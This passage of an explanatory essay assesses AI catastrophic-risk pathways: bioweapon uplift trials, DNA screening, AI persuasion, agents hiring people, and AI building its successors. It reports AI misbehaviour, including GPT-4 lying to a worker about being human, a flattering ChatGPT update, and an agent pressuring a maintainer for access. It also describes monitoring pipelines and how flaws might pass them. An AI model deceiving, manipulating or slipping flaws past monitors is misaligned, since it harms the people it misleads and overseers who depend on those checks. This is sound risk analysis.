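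| Release | Somewhat, with planning | Somebody has to do it, and the result is hard to predict. |

Attacks are rare partly because the people with the intent seldom have the skill. Most people also simply don't want to be terrorists, as the researcher David Manheim says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the intent and some of the skill. According to Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, it had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with scientific training, and some members really were trying to bring about the apocalypse. Its nerve gas killed people, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. AI would probably give the most help to groups like this, which have plenty of intent but not quite enough competence.

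Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that the length of the chain protects us. If an attack takes seven steps, and each has an even chance of working, the chance that all of them work is:

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8 per cent

Even if AI made one of the steps certain, the chance would rise only to about 1.6 per cent. But this calculation may be too comforting. People can often repeat a step that failed, although a beginner may well fail again for the same reason. And help with every step multiplies just as the failures do. If AI raised each step from 50 to 70 per cent, the result would be:

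0.7⁷ ≈ 8 per cent

That is ten times the original chance. How much AI raises the chance therefore depends heavily on whether it helps with most of the steps or only a few, and the best way to find out is to watch people attempt them.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment of this kind, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial aimed to measure *uplift*, which is how much more a person achieves with AI help than with other available means. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They used a harmless virus in tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, while the other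 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no instruction in how to do the work.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). These figures rest on only nine people, so they are weak evidence that AI has no effect. If two more members of the AI group had finished, their group would have been ahead by 7.8 per cent to 6.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by the team that ran the trial, also warns that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance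 of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

The separate tasks are more informative because more people completed them. The AI group did better at four of the five. For example, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells with AI and 55 per cent without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or made it more than two and a half times as high. The gains don't seem to have compounded across tasks. The model estimated that AI made success at all three core tasks together only about 1.3 times as likely, perhaps because the same few able people tended to succeed at everything.

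Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in learning to do things by hand. But SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A better chatbot could avoid those errors, so it might help beginners more in the next trial even though it cannot give them manual skills.

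### Newer models and trained users

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models they tested are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not measure whether AI helps people obtain either.

Beginners already gain far more from AI on biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, giving them up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only the internet to help them.

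The models often did better still when they worked alone. One widely used test has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Experts averaged 22 per cent on it, beginners with AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent by themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. People evidently got much less help from the models than was available. That gap could close as users become more practised, even if the models don't improve.

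A fourfold gain in accuracy and a 1.4-fold gain in laboratory success are not directly comparable, but together they fit the view that AI helps much more with knowledge than with laboratory work.

The trial is also weak evidence about trained users. A biologist can spot a wrong answer, ask a better question and act on the reply. Hong and colleagues think this may be why AI has done better in projects with trained researchers than it did with their beginners. But an expert may gain less from AI because he already knows most of what it could tell him. There are far fewer trained biologists than beginners, but each starts with much more of the necessary knowledge and skill, so even a modest gain could matter more.

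### What the developers say about their own models

The Hindustan Times article reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. OpenAI rates its leading models "High" for biological capability as a precaution and does not claim to have proved that they reach that level.

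Anthropic has two thresholds for the help a model could give with chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons, and Anthropic treats it as reached. CB-2 covers new ones. In the June 2026 technical report for its model Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. It also said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help attackers who had substantial resources. This does not conflict with the finding of Hong's trial, because the trial tested beginners, who are very different from such attackers.

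In these self-assessments, each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its model has crossed them. It may have a reason to exaggerate the danger, since a dangerous model sounds powerful, and a reason to understate it, since it wants to sell the model. "Cannot rule out" is also a weak claim, and it may remain true for years because nobody can ethically run the experiment that would settle the matter. Safeguards cost the companies money and annoy some customers, which suggests the worry is sincere, though fear of lawsuits and regulators could also explain the safeguards.

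### Refusals, filters and published weights

The barrier closest to the user is the model itself. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate filters to screen questions and answers. These safeguards do not seem to stop people very often, since 89.6 per cent of participants in Zhang's study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman tested one chatbot and found that its answers included steps he had not thought to ask about, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

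Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered reports like Relman's by saying that the outputs reflect public information and do not enable real harm. Hong's trial partly supports this, because people who had only the public internet did about as well on the core tasks as those with AI help. But if the companies were confident of this answer, they would not need precautionary ratings. Tighter filters could also block legitimate research, since a vaccine researcher may ask the same question as a terrorist.

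Filters work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone who has a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, can run it on their own computers. When a developer publishes the weights, users can leave out the filters and retrain the model until it stops refusing. Nielsen cites early work by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found that retraining an open model to help with dangerous biology cost only a few hundred dollars. That model is now obsolete, and newer refusals may be harder to remove, but a user who has the weights can keep trying without the developer seeing.

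A company that finds its hosted model gives too much help with biological weapons can add a filter the same day or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall published weights once people have copied them. Open weights do have benefits. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to anyone, and outside researchers can study how it works. But the authority argument depends on people being able to decline a dangerous choice. With open weights, one developer makes that choice for everyone, however careful the other developers are. It probably does so before anyone knows all that the model can do, and it cannot reverse the decision afterwards.

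A model that gives similar help without safeguards could be free to download within a year or so of June 2026, if Anthropic is right about Mythos 5 and if open models trail the best closed ones by only months, as Kapoor and Narayanan believe. Developers of open models could delay this by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data.

### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each one with known dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, it asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for before deciding whether to make it. This safeguard works whatever advice the customer has received from an AI.

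In the United States, screening of synthetic DNA orders has been mostly voluntary. Gammack, writing as a supplier, calls it "largely an honor system" in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He says screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the business.

The White House issued a stricter policy on DNA screening on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order above a minimum length with software that NIST, the American standards agency, has checked. New laboratory machines that print DNA must generally refuse any job that such software has not authorised. A laboratory that breaks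 the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

This is a real improvement, but it applies only to people who take federal research money, which excludes most terrorists. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everybody, but one with only private customers has little reason to start. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, quotes other reservations. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only in the United States, leaves out the DNA printers already in use and does not cover every route to a dangerous pathogen. Esvelt thinks some of the wording is too loose, but he welcomes the policy because it will make misuse harder.

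Congress could close the largest gap by extending screening beyond federally funded research, as bills in both chambers would do. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, even though their companies, unlike the AI companies, would have to do the screening. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep selling to Americans, which would spread it faster than a treaty could.

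It is worth asking how much protection success would bring. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on screening and also helped to fund Hong's trial, has set goals for 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, list them, and they include having more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen, and having 90 per cent of suppliers spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, the share of all suppliers that would catch a dangerous order is about:

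0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent

The share of orders caught might be higher, because the large suppliers are probably the most careful. But more than a quarter of suppliers could still miss a dangerous order, so Sentinel Bio also wants to keep buyers from learning which suppliers are lax and to have signs of misuse reported to the police. If suppliers report the orders they refuse, a buyer who tries several suppliers gives the police several chances to find him.

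AI may weaken this barrier too. Most screening checks for resemblance to known pathogens and toxins, and Gammack warns that it works less well on sequences designed with AI. Monrad and colleagues accept that many current methods may need repair because of what AI agents can now do. They are optimistic about better methods but say they would put less effort into screening if it stopped being robust.

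### Defences outside the model

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer defences such as screening. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI may make some information easier to find, but that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can already make those harder to get by screening orders, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps in the controls. These measures also work against attackers who use no AI, do not restrict what anyone may publish and, unlike controls on models, do not depend on a single barrier.

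This is a strong argument for building those defences but a weaker one for relying on them today. The White House published its screening policy 15 months after its own deadline, and the policy depends on NIST getting the money to enforce it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. SFist reports that the Trump administration has also cut some spending on biological defence. The Federation of American Scientists supports resilience but adds that it "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". A filter that delays attackers by a few months is worth having if governments use that time to build defences, but so far they have been slow to do so.

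Some defences begin only after a pathogen has started to spread. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one. Such defences can greatly reduce the harm but rarely prevent it. The first widely tested Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was a record, but more than a million people had already died.

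*Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that RAND recommends several layers of safeguards, from restricting access to detecting misuse, because no single safeguard can be enough. The article also describes Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Layers protect best when they fail independently, but one capable model could weaken several at once by helping the same person learn the science, plan the laboratory work and look for a careless supplier.

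### Somebody still has to do the work

The authority argument is right that a chatbot cannot make a pathogen. A person has to do the laboratory work or pay a laboratory to do it. But neither that person nor the AI needs authority over any vital system. If a biological attack succeeded with an AI's help, it would disprove the claim in step 2 that such control is necessary. The evidence so far does not show that current models could make such an attack succeed, but it does show that keeping AI away from power stations and missiles would not reduce this danger.

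The need for a human helper protects against an attack, because the helper may lose his nerve, make himself ill or tell a friend, and the police can arrest him. This protection is weaker if the helpers don't know what they are helping with. SFist notes that customers can already contract out laboratory work in parts, and that chatbots can help to coordinate it. Sentinel Bio has begun a programme on the security of contract research companies and automated laboratories. Staff at these companies and laboratories may be the last people able to stop an attack before release, but only if they ask what the work is for.

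## Persuading and paying people to act

An AI needs a human helper for any physical task it cannot do itself. Pinker thought this need would keep AI powerless, and RAND's researchers counted persuading people among the things an AI would have to do to cause extinction. The harder it is to get people's help, the more protection this need gives. An AI, or somebody using one, can persuade people, pay them, deceive them about who is asking, or advise people who already rely on it.

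### Debate champions and fundraisers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

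The AI did better than every human group, even though the researchers offered most of the human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000 and let the debaters choose the issues.

| Persuaders | Experience and preparation | Average shift, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 conversations each over a career; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
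| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Chosen from 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 points |
| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 points |

The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It sent 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner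 was giving them false information.

The fourth experiment measured action. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and Claude an extra 21.3 pence:

21.3 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 3.2 times as much

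The first version of the paper, in June, put the ratio at nearly three. That figure is rough, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave. An AI that needed to change people's minds lastingly would probably have to keep talking to them, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would work. But someone who only has to do one thing, such as send a payment, may need to stay convinced for only an hour.

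### Whether a donation tests the prediction

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. They had considered an experiment in which participants could give up a £20 bonus to charity, but objected that the cost was small and that people often give to charity voluntarily, so such tests may not show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

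The same objection is stronger for a £1 bonus, and Narayanan and Kapoor raised it before anyone knew these results. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call the donation low-stakes. The prediction was also about trained people, particularly those working in teams and with simple automated tools. The canvassers worked alone, could not paste in prepared text and could not type while they waited for a reply. So the experiment does not refute the prediction.

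The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers slowed it down, which weakens one reason for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They argued that speed gives machines a decisive advantage in chess but matters little in most other tasks, and that trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can achieve in persuasion. Anyone who still accepts the prediction needs a different reason, such as that people resist a harmful request however many arguments come with it. That is plausible, because many facts presented at once can move somebody who has hardly thought about a policy, and the AI's lead was smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue.

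The writer Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to bring human abilities to their limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and that better AI can also make people more capable. This makes the prediction harder to refute but also less reassuring, because a person whom an AI tries to manipulate may have no such help. Skilled con artists are scarce, but even an AI that was only as good as one of them could talk to thousands of people at once.

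In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but participants were led to believe they were real. When the experimenter was in the room, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum shock. When he gave his orders by telephone, only about one in five did. Some participants may have guessed that the shocks were fake. Still, the difference suggests that people would be less likely to obey an AI with no physical presence than a person in the room, though some might still obey it.

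### Agents as employers

Payment can get people's help without changing their opinions. An AI agent called Luna runs a shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave it $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two people, but it also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. People still directed Luna in some ways. They chose its goal and signed the lease, and according to Moneywise, staff at Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, still approve significant purchases. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers, so they have a legal employer to complain to.

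The website RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire strangers for single tasks. Semafor describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. People had presumably assigned it to the convention, but it seems to have decided on the delivery by itself.

For most of the site's jobs, outsiders can't tell whether a person directed the AI, or whether an AI was involved at all. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected 303 job posts that February and found that 99 had come through channels meant for software, which people can also use. Heise's *Rent a human* also notes that people write some of the requests. Workers can't tell either, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including everyone who had used the software channels.

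The median pay was 25 dollars. One task was to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time, and another was to find a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 posts, only one of them harmless. They wrote the rules after studying these posts, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. They also found that the site lacked even such basic checks.

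So far the site has been better at attracting workers than at employing them. The 303 posts offered 12,049 places, and Mehta and Deshkumar's figures imply that workers had filled between 0.8 and 2.4 per cent. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. RentAHuman has since told the startup investor Y Combinator that it supplies workers for projects including an AI-managed laundromat, though it was promoting itself.

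*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent could commit physical crimes by hiring people who can drive cars and move objects. This is true if the workers do what it asks. In the documented cases, people have delivered beer and stocked shelves for an AI, which is little evidence of how many would knowingly do something dangerous for one.

### A fake finance chief

People can also do harm because they are mistaken about who is giving the orders. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud until joining a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues, all of whom were AI-generated fakes. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million and discovered the fraud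 only after checking with head office.

Human criminals directed the AI in this case. Their success doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction either, because the employee thought the payments were part of the job and never agreed to act against anyone's interest. An AI wouldn't need to persuade people to do harm if it could make the harmful act look routine.

AI systems can also lie about who they are without a criminal telling them to. In a 2023 test before its release, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a puzzle of the kind websites use to keep out bots. When the worker it approached through a hiring site asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, and the worker helped. Researchers had set the task and suggested the hiring site, but the model came up with the excuse itself.

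Fraud can also pay for other kinds of help. At RentAHuman's median price, the money stolen from Arup would buy:

25,000,000 ÷ 25 = 1,000,000 tasks

Money would therefore not be much of an obstacle to an AI that could steal on this scale. But it would still need a million people to accept the work, and how little work is traded on RentAHuman suggests that organising them would be much harder than paying them.

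### People who already take the AI's advice

An AI that people consult every day doesn't have to find or pay helpers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. The fault came from training, without anyone directing the model to mislead people, and it reached a very large number of users at once. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor list the harm from such flattery among the effects of AI that surprised most observers, but they also point out that the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted had not happened.

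Developers could also bias this advice deliberately. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build the most persuasive models could gain influence by deciding which positions the models argue for. This is a danger of concentrated human power rather than of an AI escaping control, because people would remain in charge. Advice that is slightly wrong on many subjects could do a lot of damage over time. But to cause a sudden catastrophe, an AI would probably need the trust of particular people with dangerous access, such as the commanders who advise a president.

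### How many people can keep a secret

A donation takes one person and harms nobody, and the fraud at Arup took one deceived employee. Something closer to global harm, such as building an arsenal or attacking many power stations by hand, could take hundreds of helpers. If each of *n* helpers independently stays silent with probability *p*, the chance that nobody gives the plan away is:

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ

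| Chance that each helper stays silent | 10 helpers | 100 helpers | 1,000 helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent | 0.003 per cent | Practically zero |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.004 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |

A small group can keep a secret fairly easily, but a large group can do so only if its members are almost perfectly loyal. This is a real obstacle to any plan whose helpers understand it. However, helpers may not decide independently whether to talk. Members of a cult may all stay silent for the same reason, and one person who goes to the police may encourage others to follow.

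The calculation also assumes that every helper has a secret to give away. Suppose that an AI divides a plan among 100 people so that 95 of the jobs look innocent and only five look suspicious. If each of those five stays silent with a probability of 90 per cent, the chance of secrecy is no longer 0.003 per cent:

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 per cent

Criminals have used unwitting helpers without AI. In February 2017 two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing the nerve agent VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. They said they thought they were filming a prank, and that the men who hired them had paid them for similar pranks before. Malaysian prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges against both women. Online marketplaces make this kind of deception easier to organise because, as Mehta and Deshkumar point out, workers see only their own task and never have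 to meet.

Dividing up the work creates more pieces that can go wrong, and a worker who doesn't know the purpose of a task can't sensibly correct a mistake in it. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped to enrich uranium, most without knowing that it was for a bomb. But they had managers who knew, and the American government guarded the site. An AI hiring strangers would have to do the managers' work remotely. Banks, suppliers and hiring sites might also notice a pattern that no single worker could see, but only if the AI used the same few companies and somebody there was looking.

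### The cost of looking for a helper

Some dangerous tasks are hard to disguise, so an AI would have to find somebody willing to do them knowingly. It could approach far more people than a human recruiter could. Suppose that it contacts 100,000 people, that one in 10,000 agrees, and that one in 1,000 of the others reports it:

Recruits: 100,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10

Reports: 99,990 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 100

The search would produce ten reports for every recruit. Those reports might not stop the plan, because the police already receive far more reports of suspicious messages than they can investigate. An AI could draw fewer reports per recruit by approaching only people who seemed likely to agree. In AISI's test, an agent chose to pressure a software maintainer who had exactly the access it wanted, but he refused.

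The people with the most dangerous access usually work under the most oversight. Armed forces generally require at least two people to act together to launch a nuclear weapon. If an AI had a one in 100 chance of persuading each of two officers, and the chances were independent, it would have a one in 10,000 chance of persuading both. But the same fake order might fool both officers, so they need a way to verify it that doesn't depend on the apparent sender.

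A simple question can be enough to check a caller's identity. In July 2024, someone using an AI imitation of the voice of Ferrari's chief executive called another Ferrari executive about a confidential deal. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

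## AI systems that help build their successors

An AI that works inside the company that built it doesn't need to recruit helpers, because researchers there give it tasks, passwords and computers every day to save themselves time. A company can start using a model this way months before customers see it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 without releasing them, and that these models have recently sped up its research.

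In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that if risk comes mainly from deployment, the speed at which AI methods improve does not directly affect it. They have since conceded that development carries risks too, as when agents break out of tests. A less visible risk is that a model can help write the code and prepare the data for its successor. The developer decides how much of this work to give the model before customers decide what to let its successor do.

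### What the developers let AI do

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to the shared code it runs, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts trivial and important lines alike and doesn't show who decided what the code should do. Anthropic's August risk report described the share only as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

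Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the term comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI. An AI that "collaborates" does large parts of a task under close human direction. One that "leads" can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. At the top level, an AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution to use with nobody involved. Anthropic placed more than 90 per cent of its work in August at "collaborates" or "leads", and none at the top level.

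"Leads" describes how much of the work the AI does, not how much authority it has. An agent could do nearly all of a project and still need permission to start a training run, or do very little and have access to every computer. *When AI builds itself* describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours. The engineer had let an AI work directly on the computers used to train AI, for the ordinary reason that it was quick.

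In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for each day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people.

OpenAI also says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to release a model. High-level planning makes up very little of what the agents write.

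All these figures come from the companies, which chose the definitions and hold the records. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the problem of AI evaluating AI's work. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the claim that its product can do a researcher's job may appeal to investors.

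### From one model's flaw to the next model's users

An AI agent might make a mistake in the code that trains a new model, or it might prepare training data to serve an aim that nobody gave it. Either could hurt people outside the company only if several checks failed in turn.

| Step | What has to go wrong | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent puts a flaw into the training code, the training examples or the program that scores answers | The agent errs or pursues an unwanted aim | A monitor that examines each action |
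| The flaw enters the company's shared code or data | Reviewers miss it | Automated review, human review and software tests |
| Training carries it into the next model | It changes what the model learns, and nobody notices during the run | Measurements during training and comparison with older models |
| The company releases the model | Tests miss the behaviour, or the model hides it | Safety tests, outside evaluators and a period of internal use |
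| The flaw harms users | Many people rely on the model before anyone traces the fault | Gradual release, customers' own safeguards and withdrawal |

Most of the steps in this process have already happened. The ChatGPT update that flattered its users in 2025 picked up that fault in training, passed OpenAI's tests and reached the public, all within one release. OpenAI's research model learned to probe its surroundings partly because some training exercises rewarded it for doing so, though that model never reached customers. But no company has publicly traced harm to its users to a flaw that one of its models introduced into the next.

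Reading the training data may not be enough to prevent a model from passing its traits to its successor. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a fondness for owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, which never mentioned owls, and it also began to prefer owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting points. The experiment was artificial and the preference harmless, but the same condition holds when a developer uses one of its models to make training data for a close relative.

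Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer that reads each proposed code change. When the company tested it on old changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website. That is useful, since very good engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would have missed about two-thirds of them too. People also notice a website bug when the site breaks, while a flaw in training data might produce a model that works well but behaves badly in one respect.

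People used to provide the main check on code, and Anthropic says that their review has become a bottleneck. The monitoring figures show how little of the agents' work a person could ever read. Mint reports that Anthropic's systems analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked one in 47,000:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 47,000 ≈ 21,000 blocked decisions

A separate system examines transcripts afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 for more automated checks, and about 50 of those go to a person. Business Today reports that one or two in every 1,000 transcripts are flagged, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, so a person looks at roughly one in every one to two million. Most of the others are surely harmless, and no company could employ enough people to read them all. But whether a person ever sees a dangerous transcript depends almost entirely on AI selecting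 it.

The checks may also share a weakness, because Claude writes most of the code, reviews it, and judges whether coding sessions succeeded. A model reviewing code may miss mistakes made by the closely related model that wrote it. Anthropic says that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". That would happen only if each generation added or passed on more flaws than people removed, and nobody has published a measurement of either rate.

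### How fast the loop is turning

Flaws are harder to catch when new models arrive at shorter intervals. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a sentence calling a figure above two plausible.

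Newer evidence has largely superseded the public statement. After examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The report concludes that, on tasks with a clear specification, Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up comes from AI.

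Both numbers are uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR would accept any value from 1.3 to 3 for the first. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Readers cannot resolve the uncertainty themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

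Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls in October, they estimated that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence and has criticized Anthropic's surveys before. In May, METR (2026) pointed out that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Even if the employees were right, the company as a whole would speed up far less. Anthropic cites *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing which says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. Suppose that AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up would be:

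1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6 times

Even if AI instantly did 80 per cent of the work of building its successor, the whole job would go only five times faster. The remaining 20 per cent includes deciding which experiments are worth running and waiting for them to finish on a limited number of computers.

Twice the old pace is also a long way from a runaway process. For that, each improvement in AI would have to speed up research enough to produce another improvement at least as large. Suppose instead that one improvement makes research 10 per cent faster, that this leads to a further gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains add up to:

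10 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20 per cent

Research would end up a fifth faster and stay at that speed. Cunningham and colleagues have calculated that the real feedback is not yet self-sustaining, but its strength can change as models improve, so their result may not hold next year.

People still supply much of the skill as well. At OpenAI, over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, so agents complete an even smaller share of such work alone. It also covers six months of rapid improvement, so the share of successful tasks needing intervention may now be lower.

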